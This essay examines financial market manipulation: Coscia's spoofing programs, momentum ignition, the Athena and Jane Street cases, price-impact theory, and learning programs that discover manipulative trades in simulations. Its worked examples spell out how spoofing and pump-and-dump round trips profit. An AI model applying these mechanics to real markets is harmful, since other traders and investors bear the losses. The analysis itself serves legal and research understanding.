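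The best record of what a spoofer told a program to do comes from the case of Michael Coscia, a futures trader and the first person to be tried under the 2010 law. Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, set out the evidence for a federal appeals court. In 2011 Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from a programmer called Jeremiah Park. Park testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders in any of three circumstances:

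- a set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds
- part of a large order had traded
- the small order on the other side had traded completely

In one round in the copper market, the program offered five contracts at 32,755, slightly above the market. It then placed large bids at 32,740, 32,745 and 32,750, each one tick (the smallest possible price change) above the last. The five contracts sold. Next it bid for five contracts at 32,750 and placed offers for 184 contracts at 32,770 and then 32,765. The price dropped, the small bid traded, and the program cancelled the large offers. Coscia gained one tick on five contracts in about two-thirds of a second. Over some ten weeks the programs repeated this tens of thousands of times and earned him $1.4 million, or at most about $140 a round.

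The Korean spoofers had kept their fake orders from trading by placing them far from the market price. Coscia placed his large orders within a few ticks of the price at which he wanted to trade, so he relied on cancelling them quickly. Only 0.57 per cent of them stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of the large orders from other high-frequency traders. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 per cent of his small orders traded and 0.08 per cent of his large ones did. Other trading firms bore the losses. A witness from Citadel put his firm's loss at $480 in 400 milliseconds, and the founder of XTX Markets estimated that XTX had probably lost a few hundred thousand dollars.

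Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone quick enough could have traded with them, and that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders. The jury convicted him on all counts, and he was sentenced to three years in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017. Judge Ripple reasoned that the programs' rules, together with the trading record, showed that Coscia already intended to cancel each large order when his programs placed it.

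To follow those three rules, the programs needed a clock, the market price and a record of which of their own orders had traded. None of the rules concerns what another trader believes. The programs would have run the same way if every other participant had been a person, a program or a random number generator, though their profits would have been very different.

It is less clear what Coscia himself knew. In a deposition he said he had watched the screen and noticed "there was more trading done when one side was larger than the other". By itself, that is an observation about order flow, which a program could store as a number without any model of minds. His request for a decoy goes beyond order flow, because a decoy works only if somebody mistakes it for a genuine order. But that somebody was probably a machine, since Park took the instruction to mean that Coscia wanted to "get a reaction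 from the other algorithms".

The idea of misleading others therefore came from the person who ordered the programs, and there was evidence of it in a conversation with a programmer and in cancellation rules that a jury could read. When Byrd later replaced his hand-written spoofer with a program that learned from profit, the program placed decoy orders without anyone asking for them.

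## Momentum ignition, and whether people really follow prices

Unlike a spoofer, who wants large orders to go unfilled, a trader using momentum ignition wants orders filled, because real buying or selling moves the price. The SEC described the practice in a 2010 concept release on changes in American share trading. A fast trading firm starts a series of orders and trades to set off a rapid price move, up or down. It takes its own position early and closes it at a profit once others have joined in. James Brigagliano, an SEC official, had told a Senate subcommittee in October 2009 about "momentum" strategies "designed to prompt sharp price movements", in testimony quoted in WatersTechnology's *High-Frequency Trading Special Report*.

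The two practices can overlap. In one of the SEC's examples, a trader combines some real trades with many quickly cancelled orders to trick other firms' programs into trading more aggressively. But in pure momentum ignition, the trader places no orders that they hope will go unfilled.

### What the followers add

Suppose every share traded moves the price by half a cent, and each batch of shares trades at the average of the prices before and after it. A program that has no information about a stock priced at $100 buys 100 shares, and other traders follow.

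| Step | Price moves | Average price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program buys 100 shares | $100.00 to $100.50 | $100.25 | pays $10,025 |
| Followers buy 200 shares | $100.50 to $101.50 | $101.00 | pay $20,200 |
| The program sells 100 shares | $101.50 to $101.00 | $101.25 | receives $10,125 |

The program gains $100. Without followers, it would gain nothing, because it would sell its shares as the price fell from $100.50 back to $100.00, at the same average of $100.25 that it paid. This is the unraveling problem again, which the followers' trades solve. If the price later returns to $100, the followers will have lost $200, half to the program and half to the traders on the other side of these orders, who on balance sold at inflated prices.

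In this simple market, the program's gain is the price impact per share, times the number of shares it buys, times the number that the followers buy: 0.005 × 100 × 200 = $100. By the same formula, the program loses $100 if other traders think $100.50 is too much and sell 200 shares, so the strategy makes money only if other traders buy after it pushes the price up.

The program would also earn $100 if a pension fund bought the 200 shares in a purchase it had planned for weeks, but that coincidence would not happen reliably every round.

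### Stop-loss orders and trend followers

Some followers decide to sell long before the price moves. Many investors limit their losses with a stop-loss order, which is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Suppose the program borrows 100 shares and sells them at an average of $99.75, pushing the price from $100.00 to $99.50. This triggers stop-loss orders for 200 shares set at $99.50, and those sales push the price down to $98.50. The program then buys back 100 shares at an average of $98.75 and gains $100. It has exploited instructions the investors gave earlier, without changing what anybody thinks.

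A *positive-feedback trader* is a person or program that buys after prices rise and sells after they fall. In *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*, De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann (1990) showed that well-informed speculators can destabilize prices when other traders follow trends. Many economists had assumed that such speculators steady prices, because they buy shares when they are cheap and sell them when they are expensive.

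In an invented example of the model, a share is worth $100, and good news will raise its value to $101. Trend followers buy 100 shares for every dollar the price rose in the previous period. Investors who look only at value sell 200 shares for every dollar by which the price exceeds the share's value.

1. Without speculators, the price stays at $100 until the news becomes public and then goes to $101. In the model the share pays out its value in the next period, so trend followers have no time to react.
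2. With speculators who hear the news one period early, the price jumps immediately to $102. They are willing to pay this much because they know that the rise will attract trend followers.
3. When the news becomes public, the trend followers have seen a rise of $2 and buy 200 shares. The other investors know that the price is $1 too high and sell 200 shares, so the price stays at $102.
4. The share pays out $101, and the trend followers lose $1 on each share they bought.

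Suppose value investors sell α shares per dollar of overpricing and trend followers buy β shares per dollar of past rise. The price then rises by α/(α − β) times the value of the news. In this example α is 200 and β is 100, so a dollar of good news raises the price by $2. If β were 150, the price would rise by $4.

These speculators have real information, unlike the program in the first example, and competition between them sets the price. But they push it beyond what their information justifies because they anticipate the trend followers' next orders. All they need to know about the trend followers is β, which describes how their orders respond to prices. De Long and his co-authors suggest that people might trade this way because they expect trends to continue, use stop-loss orders, or have borrowed to invest and must sell when prices fall. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market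 Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes Wharton research on AI speculators that could jointly exploit such investors.

The model assumes that trend followers exist and never learn from their losses. It cannot tell us how common they are.

### Athena and the last two seconds of the day

The first American manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm involved real trades. According to the SEC (2014), Athena Capital Research used a program code-named Gravy to make large numbers of aggressive trades in the last two seconds of almost every trading day for six months, in order to manipulate the closing prices of thousands of NASDAQ shares.

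NASDAQ sets its closing prices in an auction at 4 p.m. Ten minutes earlier, the exchange first publishes the net imbalance in each stock, which is how many more shares people want to buy than sell at the close, or the reverse (Katten, *Bridging the Week*, 2014). When buy orders exceeded sell orders, Athena would agree to sell in the auction at whatever the closing price turned out to be. It then needed shares to deliver, and by leaving much of its buying to the final seconds, it raised the price at which it was about to sell.

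In the terms of the earlier example, Athena bought 100 shares while the price rose from $100.00 to $100.50, paying $100.25 on average. It sold them all in the auction at about $100.50, for a gain of $25. The buyers in the auction had already committed themselves, so Athena could sell without pushing the price back down and didn't need anyone to follow its trades. The case shows that a program can make money by moving a price that others have agreed to pay, but it is no evidence that people chase a rising price.

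Athena was a small firm, but it did 70 per cent of the trading in the affected shares in the seconds before the close, according to an account on JD Supra. In internal emails, Athena called its effect on prices "owning the game", ThinkAdvisor (2014) reports. The firm paid $1 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

### Jane Street in India

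A much larger case is still in progress. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street, an American trading firm, of manipulating share indices. SEBI temporarily barred the firm from Indian markets and ordered the seizure of 48.4 billion rupees. Fortune (2025) put this at $570 million and reported that Jane Street had made $4.3 billion from trading in India in a little over two years. SEBI's 105-page interim order, which the National Stock Exchange of India circulated as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), describes one day in detail.

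The trades involved Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares, and options on it. A call option gains value when the index rises, and a put option gains value when it falls. Options on the index were due to expire at the end of 17 January 2024. The index opened sharply lower that day after HDFC Bank, its largest member, published disappointing results.

Between 9:15 and 11:47, Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees (about $525 million) worth of shares and futures in the index's banks. It made up 15 to 25 per cent of all trading in most of these shares. At the same time it bought puts and sold calls, which together amounted to a bet of 321 billion rupees (about $3.9 billion) that the index would fall, 7.3 times as large as its purchases. From 11:49 it sold the shares and futures, and the index ended the day lower. Jane Street lost 616 million rupees (about $7 million) on the shares and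 futures and made 7.35 billion (about $88 million) on the options.

SEBI says the morning purchases held up the index, so other traders paid too much for calls and accepted too little for puts, and that the afternoon sales then pushed the index down before the options expired. On that day 1,615,011 people and firms traded options on the index, while only 4,675 traded all three of its biggest shares. Most option traders therefore relied on an index level set in a much smaller market where they did not trade. If SEBI is right, this was a variant of momentum ignition in which the followers traded options at prices based on the shares, rather than buying the shares that Jane Street was selling.

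SEBI found this pattern on 15 days. On three other days, and again in May 2025, it found that the firm had traded heavily near the close to move the price at which options would settle, a simpler strategy similar to Athena's. The May trades came three months after the exchange had warned the firm to stop.

#### The defence

In a letter to SEBI in August 2024, Jane Street said the trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta". Delta is how much a position gains or loses when the index moves, so the firm was claiming to have reduced its risk. In July 2025 it told its staff that it had been doing ordinary index arbitrage. Option prices imply a level for the index, and if this is higher than the level implied by share prices, a firm can buy the shares, sell the index through options and wait for the gap to close. This keeps the two markets in line, and it would have involved the same kinds of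 trade that Jane Street made that morning.

The main problem with this defence is the size of the options bet. Pure arbitrage needs roughly equal positions on both sides, but Jane Street's purchases covered only about a seventh of its bet against the index. The firm could perhaps reply that the share market was too small to cover the rest. That might explain the imbalance, but most of the position would still be a bet that the index would fall, and the firm was about to sell large amounts of the shares in that index.

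Some of SEBI's evidence is weaker than it looks. The regulator calculated Jane Street's price impact by adding up the differences between the price of each of the firm's trades and the price of the trade before it. For ICICI Bank, whose shares traded at around 1,000 rupees all morning, this gave Jane Street an upward impact of 1,653 rupees and everyone else a downward impact of 1,659. For the index as a whole, the firm's supposed impact was more than 49,000 points, when the index stood at about 47,000.

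The method produces such figures by counting the spread repeatedly. Suppose the buyer always pays 1,000.20 rupees and the seller always receives 1,000.00. Each purchase that follows a sale adds 0.20 to the buyer's total, and each sale that follows a purchase subtracts 0.20 from the seller's. After 5,000 rounds, the buyer's "impact" is 1,000 rupees, even though the price hasn't moved. The method shows that Jane Street was buying aggressively, but not how far the index would have fallen without those purchases.

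The timing is also less clear than SEBI's account suggests. The regulator attributes much of a 603-point rise in the index during the first eight minutes to Jane Street. But about 240 of those points came in the first minute, and the firm bought no shares until 43 seconds into it, although it had been buying futures since the fifth second. SEBI also chose nearly all the days it analysed from the firm's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options. Such a sample would mostly leave out days when the same trades failed to move the index or the firm lost money.

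Over the 15 days, Jane Street lost about 2 billion rupees on its trades in shares and futures and made 39 billion on options. The selection of profitable days inflates the options profit, but it doesn't explain why the firm repeatedly built a position in the morning and reversed it in the afternoon.

#### Where the case stands

Jane Street appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal. In September 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reported the firm's claim that earlier investigations had cleared it. The next month, its lawyer told the tribunal that shares in the index had risen when the firm was selling, according to *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). SEBI's own figures similarly show that ICICI Bank's shares fell slightly that January morning while Jane Street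 was buying them. But a large buyer can hold a price up without making it rise, so this does little to settle the question.

Jane Street also wants SEBI's full order logs, including who was on the other side of its trades. According to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026), SEBI replied that it had already supplied enough material and that the firm should explain its trading. The tribunal reserved its decision on the request on 21 October 2026. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that SEBI said the matter was still under investigation and had lifted the trading bar after Jane Street placed the disputed money in escrow. As of early October, the firm had not resumed trading in India.

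### Why real trades are harder to prosecute

The case against Michael Coscia rested on the fact that his large orders almost never traded, unlike his small ones. Momentum ignition leaves no such contrast, because all the orders may trade. The trader pays for the shares and risks losing money on them. Someone who has changed their mind about a company, or is hedging another position, might place the same orders.

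Intent is also harder to prove when the purchases are real. A fake bid has no use except to affect the price, but an honest purchase affects it too, so the dispute is about whether the buyer wanted that effect. Athena's emails helped to answer that question, but SEBI had to rely largely on the pattern of trading. It argued that the purchases made no economic sense on their own because they lost money. But hedges often lose money on their own, as home insurance does when the house never burns down, so a loss alone doesn't prove that the buyer meant to move the price.

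SEBI relied on a 2018 judgment of India's Supreme Court, under which proof of manipulation is enough to establish that investors were induced to trade, so it did not have to prove that anyone had followed the index. This makes a regulator's case easier to prove, but it leaves open whether people actually change what they do when they see a price move.

### Do people chase rising prices?

Research on private investors gives conflicting answers. Barber and Odean (2008), in *All That Glitters*, used trading records from American brokers and found that private investors were net buyers of shares that had just risen or fallen sharply in a day. They attribute this to attention. An investor can buy any of thousands of shares but usually sells only the few they already own, so a share that many investors notice attracts more buyers than sellers. A program that caused a sudden jump might therefore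 attract buyers even if none of them believed that price trends continue.

Such buyers can lose money. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2022) examined users of Robinhood, a trading app. The shares they bought most heavily on a given day lost an average of 4.7 per cent over the next 20 trading days, after adjusting for the wider market. The followers in the first example lose money in the same way, by buying after a rise that does not last.

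But *Individual Investor Trading and Stock Returns* (Kaniel, Saar and Titman, 2008) found that private investors on the New York Stock Exchange from 2000 to 2003 tended to buy shares that had fallen over the previous month and sell shares that had risen. If they reacted to a program's purchases in the same way, they would sell as the price rose, and the program would lose money.

These findings can be reconciled. A jump in one day may catch people's attention, while a gradual rise over a month may persuade them to take their profits. The users of a phone app in 2020 may also differ from the investors of 2000. But none of these studies can isolate the effect of the price, because a share that jumps by 10 per cent has often been in the news, and its buyers may be responding to the news. To test whether the price itself changes what people do, someone has to move it at random.

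#### Moving prices in the laboratory

In *Price manipulation in an experimental asset market* (Veiga and Vorsatz, 2009), twelve people traded an asset that had either a high or a low value, and only three of them knew which. In some sessions, the experimenters added a program that had no information about the value. It bought a fixed number of shares early on and then sold them all.

When the asset had a low value, the final price was significantly higher in the sessions with the program. The program's purchases and sales should have roughly cancelled out, so the difference probably came from how the people reacted. Presumably some of them took the early buying as a sign that somebody knew the value was high, as investors do in Allen and Gale's model. When the value was high, the program made little difference.

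The experiment clearly shows that a program with no model of minds can change what people do, since the program followed a fixed schedule and did not even respond to prices. But it lost money on average, although it made a profit in some rounds. A program that learned from profit would have abandoned this schedule, so the experiment is better evidence that such a program can influence people than that doing so is profitable.

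People may also respond differently to the same price when they suspect that programs are trading. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018), in *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, ran laboratory markets of a kind in which prices often climb far above what the asset will pay out. These bubbles were clearly smaller when people expected some of the other traders to be programs. Perhaps they thought a program would be less likely to overpay, so they had less hope of selling to one later.

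#### Moving prices in real markets

Colin Camerer tested bettors at American racetracks in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998). At these tracks the odds depend on how much people have bet on each horse, so a large bet visibly shortens a horse's odds. Camerer picked pairs of horses with similar odds, bet $500 or $1,000 on one of them, and cancelled the bet before the race. Other bettors tended slightly to bet on the chosen horse, but the overall effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. Camerer suggests that some people took the bet as information and others did not, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out.

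Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, allow similar tests. Rhode and Strumpf made random trades in a market on the 2000 American presidential election and reported in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* that prices soon returned to roughly their earlier levels.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a much larger experiment. They shocked prices at random in 817 markets and then recorded them every hour. The effects had partly faded after 60 days but were still visible. Because the shocks were random, news can't explain these effects. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading, or an outside source of probabilities to compare with the price.

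A price can stay where somebody pushed it even if nobody followed, though. In a quiet market, perhaps nobody cared enough to trade against it. Momentum ignition works only if the price moves further in the same direction, and even a partial return hurts the strategy. Suppose a trader's purchases raise a contract from 50 to 55 cents, at an average price of 52.5, and the price then falls back to 53. Selling the same number of contracts would take the price from 53 down to 48, at an average of 50.5, so the trader loses two cents on each. Rasooly and Rozzi's result is much more encouraging for someone who wants to mislead the public about a probability than for someone who wants to profit from trading in the same market.

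#### People or programs?

The laboratory results are about people, and most of the racetrack evidence presumably is too. In both settings, people sometimes respond when a meaningless trade moves the price, but their response is uneven and often too weak to make the trade profitable. Evidence from modern financial markets is harder to interpret because buying after a price rise can leave the same record whether a person or a program does it.

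Very fast responses help to separate programs from people. Coscia's programs could finish a round in under a second, which is hardly enough time for a person to notice a price change, decide what to do and enter an order. Anyone who responded that quickly must almost always have been using a program. Over minutes or hours, both people and programs can respond, and one may set off the other. A program's purchase could trigger other programs, and somebody could then see the larger rise in a list of the day's biggest movers on their phone and react to a price that mostly other programs had moved.

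Separating these effects would take records showing who placed each order and whether a person or a program chose it, preferably combined with price changes made at random. The Indian regulator's order comes closer than most public documents, but its count of 1.6 million option traders does not separate people from programs. The records Jane Street has requested would at least identify the traders on the other side. SEBI considers their identities irrelevant because it does not allege that any of them colluded with the firm.

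## Making money from one's own effect on the price

In the momentum-ignition example, a program that nobody followed broke even only because every share traded moved the price by the same half cent. If large trades move the price less per share than small ones do, a program can profit from its own trades even when nobody follows it.

### A round trip that pays

A price-impact function is a formula for how far a trade of a given size moves the price. It summarizes the reactions of everyone else in the market, but contains only a number of shares and a change in price.

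Suppose that buying v shares of a stock raises its price by 0.1√v dollars, that selling v shares lowers it by the same amount, and that each trade fills at the average of the prices before and after it. A *round trip* is a series of trades that leaves the trader with as many shares as at the start. In this example, a program makes a round trip by buying 100 shares in four batches and selling them in a single trade.

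| Trade | Price moves | Average price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 25 shares | $100.00 to $100.50 | $100.25 | pays $2,506.25 |
| Buys 25 shares | $100.50 to $101.00 | $100.75 | pays $2,518.75 |
| Buys 25 shares | $101.00 to $101.50 | $101.25 | pays $2,531.25 |
| Buys 25 shares | $101.50 to $102.00 | $101.75 | pays $2,543.75 |
| Sells 100 shares | $102.00 to $101.00 | $101.50 | receives $10,150 |

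The purchases cost $10,100, so the program gains $50. The other traders lose the same amount, because they sold the program 100 shares and bought them back at a higher price. The price is now $101, and the program could start again from there.

With a linear impact of 0.02v dollars, each purchase of 25 shares still raises the price by 50 cents. But selling 100 shares now pushes the price from $102 back to $100. The shares sell for an average of $101, and the gain is zero.

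An optimizer that tried sequences of trades in the square-root formula would find the $50 by arithmetic alone. If the formula described a real market, the optimizer would exploit the people in it without representing them, unless the formula counts as a crude model of their minds.

### When impact has to be linear

Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, worked out which impact functions rule out such gains. They imagined a "market watcher" who has no opinion about where the price is going but is "an excellent student of the relation between trades and price changes". Dealers set the prices in their model, but they took the impact function as given and deliberately left out how dealers form beliefs about what the asset is worth.

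They call a round trip a *price manipulation* if its expected profit is positive. This definition does not require purpose, deception or harm, so it applies to programs as easily as to people.

Their main result is that if permanent impact works the same way at all times, and the trader can trade often enough, only linear impact rules out price manipulation. The proof goes through the ways in which impact could fail to be linear and finds a profitable round trip for each:

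- If buying moves the price more than selling the same amount does, the trader buys the same number of shares many times in a row and then sells them in equal batches.
- If large trades move the price less than in proportion to their size, the trader buys in small pieces and sells in large ones, as in the table.
- If large trades move it more than in proportion, the trader buys in large pieces and sells in small ones.

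In the first case, the expected profit grows with the square of the number of trades, while the risk grows more slowly. By trading enough, a trader could therefore make the expected profit as large as they liked and the risk negligible by comparison. Huberman and Stanzl argue that no market could survive this, because the trader would always want to trade more.

Even when price impact is linear, a trader can profit from it if it changes over time. In one example, the price starts at $10, each share bought raises it by $1 in the first two periods, and trades have no effect in the third. The trader buys one share for $11 and another for $12, then sells both for $12 each and gains $1. Athena exploited a similar difference in impact when it bought just before the close and sold in the auction.

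### Impact that fades

Permanent impact is a strong assumption, because prices often drift back after a trade. Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, let impact decay and asked which combinations of shape and decay rule out profitable round trips. He found that exponential decay, in which impact shrinks by the same proportion every minute, is compatible only with linear impact. A trader can complete the whole round trip before the impact has faded much, so the impact is effectively permanent.

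This argument fails for power-law decay, which researchers often find in market data. If impact is inversely proportional to the square root of the time since the trade, it halves between the first second and the fourth, and also between the first millisecond and the fourth. A good part of the impact therefore disappears during even a very short round trip. Gatheral showed that some combinations of power-law decay and non-linear impact still allow manipulation, but did not settle whether others do.

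Lee (2026) settled the open cases in *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models*. With power-law decay, profitable round trips are possible if the formula applies a nonlinear power law to the speed of trading, as Gatheral's does. If the formula first adds up the fading effects of past trades and then applies the square root, no round trip is profitable. In both versions, large trades move the price less per share than small ones, so we can't tell from that alone whether a market can be exploited.

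### Temporary costs

Trades also have temporary costs, which change the price a trader gets without moving later prices. Huberman and Stanzl found that temporary costs need not be linear. The simplest is half the spread on each share. In the square-root example the program trades 200 shares, so a cost of 25 cents a share would use up the whole $50 gain. But the program can still profit by trading more. If it buys 100 shares four times and sells 400, the gain rises eightfold to $400, while the cost rises only fourfold to $200.

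Other costs rise with the size of the order, because a large order uses up the best prices. If each share costs an extra 0.4 cents for every share in the order, the total in the original example is again $50, of which $40 comes from the big sale. The program should then trade less. If it buys one share four times and sells all four at once, it gains 40 cents and pays only eight cents in costs.

A spread therefore makes small round trips unprofitable, and costs that rise with size do the same for large ones. Lee proved a similar result for fading impact. When large trades move the price less than in proportion to their size, neither cost alone rules out profitable round trips, but both together do if they are high enough.

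### Is the $50 really there?

There is good evidence that impact is not linear. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) covers 178 trading days in Apple shares, and a square root fitted the data clearly better than a straight line. But the paper measured the impact of whole purchases, reconstructed from the small orders that made them up, so buying 100 shares in the example should raise the price by $1 however the program splits them. In the table the price rises by $2 because the formula treats each batch as if it came from a new buyer.

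Guéant (2013), in *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear*, showed that price impact can be curved without making round trips profitable. In his model, the more shares a trader has already bought, the less each further share moves the price. He attributes this to others noticing the buying, expecting more of it, and offering more shares. If the price rises with the square root of the number of shares bought, it goes from $100.00 to $101.00 as the program buys its 100 shares and returns along the same path as it sells them, so the program gains nothing. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) also combines curved impact with unprofitable round trips, by modelling the orders that other traders place against a price move.

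A profitable round trip may thus be a weakness in the market or a mistake in the formula. An optimizer trained on the formula will find it either way, but will make money from real people only if the weakness is in the market. The same caution applies to *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026), in which an optimized program drove a simulated price up and down in cycles. In a simplified version of the paper's equations, the sustained cycles disappeared when price impact was linear.

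### A learner in an exploitable market

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained a model-free learner in a market where they had already proved that profitable round trips exist. The learner starts and ends each 21-step episode with no shares, and at each step it can buy or sell up to 15 shares, including fractions of a share. Buying v shares permanently raises the price by 0.0001 × v^0.1 and adds a temporary cost of 0.0003 × v per share. Random noise also moves the price.

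The exponent of 0.1 is much further from linear than a square root's 0.5. Buying 15 shares moves the price only 1.3 times as far as buying one, so the cheap way to raise the price is to make many tiny purchases. Twenty purchases of 0.07 shares raise it by about 0.0015, while selling all 1.4 shares at once lowers it by only 0.0001. There is no spread, and the temporary cost rises with trade size, so trading costs cannot rule out profitable small round trips.

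The program takes three inputs: its inventory, the time step and the price. It uses two neural networks instead of a table of Q-values. One sets how much to trade, and the other estimates the long-run reward from that trade. Training lasted 500 episodes, or about 10,500 trades. At first the program mixed purchases and sales. By the end of training, it bought during the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last one.

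Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a method that is given the form of the impact formula but not its three numbers. This method estimates them from either 500 or 5,000 simulated purchases, each made at a constant speed, and then calculates the best strategy for those estimates. The researchers also calculated two strategies from the true numbers. One was the best their search could find, and the other was limited to one buying speed and one selling speed.

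The table gives the average gain per round trip over 1,000 test runs, in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of money. The rows for estimated numbers are averages over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure. An asterisk marks a gain that would arise by chance less than five per cent of the time. The estimated rows have no asterisks because each repetition had its own test.

| Strategy | High volatility (0.0168) | Middle (0.003) | Low (0.002) |
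|---|---|---|---|
| True numbers, best strategy found | 48 | 25 | 23* |
| True numbers, two speeds | 32 | 14 | 13* |
| Estimated from 500 purchases | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Estimated from 5,000 purchases | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Model-free learner, 500 episodes | 11 | 5* | 5* |

At high volatility, no strategy made a statistically significant gain, even with the true numbers. This was the realistic level, which Tsaknaki and colleagues based on Microsoft shares in April 2018. The other two levels are less than a fifth as high. Noise does not change the expected gain in this model, so the result doesn't show that the opportunity had gone. A gain as small as the learner's would take roughly 30,000 round trips to distinguish from noise.

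At middle volatility, the learner did better than either version of the estimating method. Tsaknaki and colleagues also describe the gains from the two-speed strategy and from the 5,000-purchase estimates as significant, but their figures don't support this. The first gain has a p-value of 0.07, and the second passed the test in only five per cent of repetitions, about what chance would produce. At low volatility, 5,000 purchases were enough for good estimates, and the estimating method earned more than twice as much as the learner.

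Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that a learner can beat a method that uses the correct formula when data are scarce, and with 500 examples each, it clearly did. But the second method had to estimate the formula's parameters, and it treated its estimates as exact. At middle volatility and with 500 purchases, it estimated the exponent at 0.79, with a standard error of 0.94, when the true value was 0.1, and it traded as if 0.79 were correct. A method that traded less when its estimates were poor would have avoided much of the loss. The learner also chose its own trades during training and received the reward for each, while the estimating method had to work from purchases at constant speed.

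The learner's gains were tiny. At the two lower volatilities, it earned 0.0005 per round trip, about a fifth of what the best known strategy earned. At middle volatility, its results varied so much that it would have lost money on nearly half of its round trips. Its gain there was still statistically significant, while the best strategy's larger gain was not, because the learner traded in smaller amounts and its results varied less than the best strategy's. A fee of about 0.0002 per share would have cancelled most or all of the learner's profit.

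### How much the learner discovered

A more serious problem is the reward in this experiment. Equation 11 of the paper defines the reward at each step as the price times the number of shares bought, minus the temporary cost. Purchases therefore count as income and sales as expenses, the opposite of the paper's formula for the trader's cash. If the program bought a share for $1.00 and sold it for $1.01, equation 11 would give a loss of one cent.

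Tsaknaki and colleagues note that this reward favours buying at every step, and they link this to the direction of the learned strategy. In an appendix, they reverse the sign so that the reward matches the cash formula, and the program instead sells for 20 steps and buys everything back at the end. This strategy should be just as profitable as the original, because purchases and sales have equal and opposite effects on the price. The corrected reward can therefore still lead to a manipulative strategy, but the reward, not the market, determined the strategy's direction.

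The rules also require the program to sell at step 21 whatever it has bought by step 20. Any program that keeps buying for 20 steps will therefore produce the pattern of a pump-and-dump, even if it has learned nothing about its effect on the price.

Discounting encourages the same pattern. With a discount factor of 0.99, a payment 20 steps away counts for about 18 per cent less. Under the corrected reward, selling a share for $1 now and buying it back for $1 at the end would therefore look like a gain of about 18 cents. By comparison, the manipulation relies on a price change of less than a fifth of a cent.

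The size of the trades is harder to explain in this way. A program that responded only to the immediate reward would buy the maximum of 15 shares at every step. By the paper's formula for expected cash, steady buying followed by a single sale loses money if the program buys more than about 0.14 shares a step. Such a strategy can earn at most about 0.0005, at 0.07 shares a step, and the learner earned roughly this much. Its trades also shrank during training. The learner therefore seems to have found a suitable trade size itself, although the market guaranteed an opportunity and the rules supplied the final sale.

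To test whether the program had learned to use its permanent effect on the price, researchers could train the same program in a market where its trades had no such effect. If it still traded in one direction for 20 steps, the pattern would have come from the reward and the forced closing trade.

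## Programs that learned to manipulate simulated markets

Tsaknaki and colleagues built a market with no other traders, only a formula for the price. Researchers have also trained programs in markets with simulated traders whose orders move the price, so a program can profit from how the others react. How much such an experiment proves depends on how much of the manipulation its designers supplied, and in the earliest one they supplied nearly all of it.

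### Spoofing as a ready-made action

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, modeled trading as movement on a grid of two rows and three columns. In a rising market, a trader wants to reach the top right square, which represents the largest holdings of two contracts. Moving up means buying the first contract, and moving right means buying the second. Nobody is selling the second contract at the top middle square, so the trader can't enter it. A trader in the top left corner therefore needs four moves (down, right, right and up) to reach the top right.

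The trader can also choose a "manipulative" version of each move. A manipulative purchase stands for spoofing and then buying at a better price. It shifts the obstacle from the top row to the bottom row, so the trader can go straight across in two moves. Because every move cost 1, spoofing was the best choice from that corner. Raising the cost of manipulative moves to 4.53, as if a regulator fined spoofers, made honest trading best everywhere. Making spoofing work only half the time, or one time in ten, did not eliminate it completely.

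Despite the paper's title, its trading program did not learn by trial and error. Martínez-Miranda and his co-authors used value iteration, which calculates the best move in each situation when all the rules are known. One of those rules was that fake orders bring out willing sellers. Researchers can therefore use the model to compare fines with other deterrents, but not to find out whether a program would discover spoofing.

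In 2024, Gu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a spoofer, but they programmed most of the spoofing in advance. Their simulated market held a market maker, 12 zero-intelligence traders and 12 traders that used recent orders to estimate which prices others would accept. Whenever the spoofer arrived, it automatically bid for 200 units just below the best bid and offered one unit for sale. It learned only what price to ask for that one unit. It earned more than an older spoofer with a fixed pricing rule, but so did a spoofer whose markup the researchers had found by trying values in steps of ten.

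### Pumping up a price for trend followers

In a 2020 paper, Takanobu Mizuta asked whether an AI could manipulate a market "at its own discretion". He used a genetic algorithm, which tests a population of candidate strategies, keeps the ones that score best, and combines and randomly alters them to make the next generation. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, the algorithm arrived at a pump-and-dump strategy in an artificial market with trend followers. A strategy that happened to buy early and sell after the trend followers had bought would make money and survive, although nothing in the selection process represents why they bought.

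The trend followers were part of the market's design, and De Long and his co-authors had shown thirty years earlier that speculators can profit from such traders. The new result was that blind variation and selection could find this opportunity.

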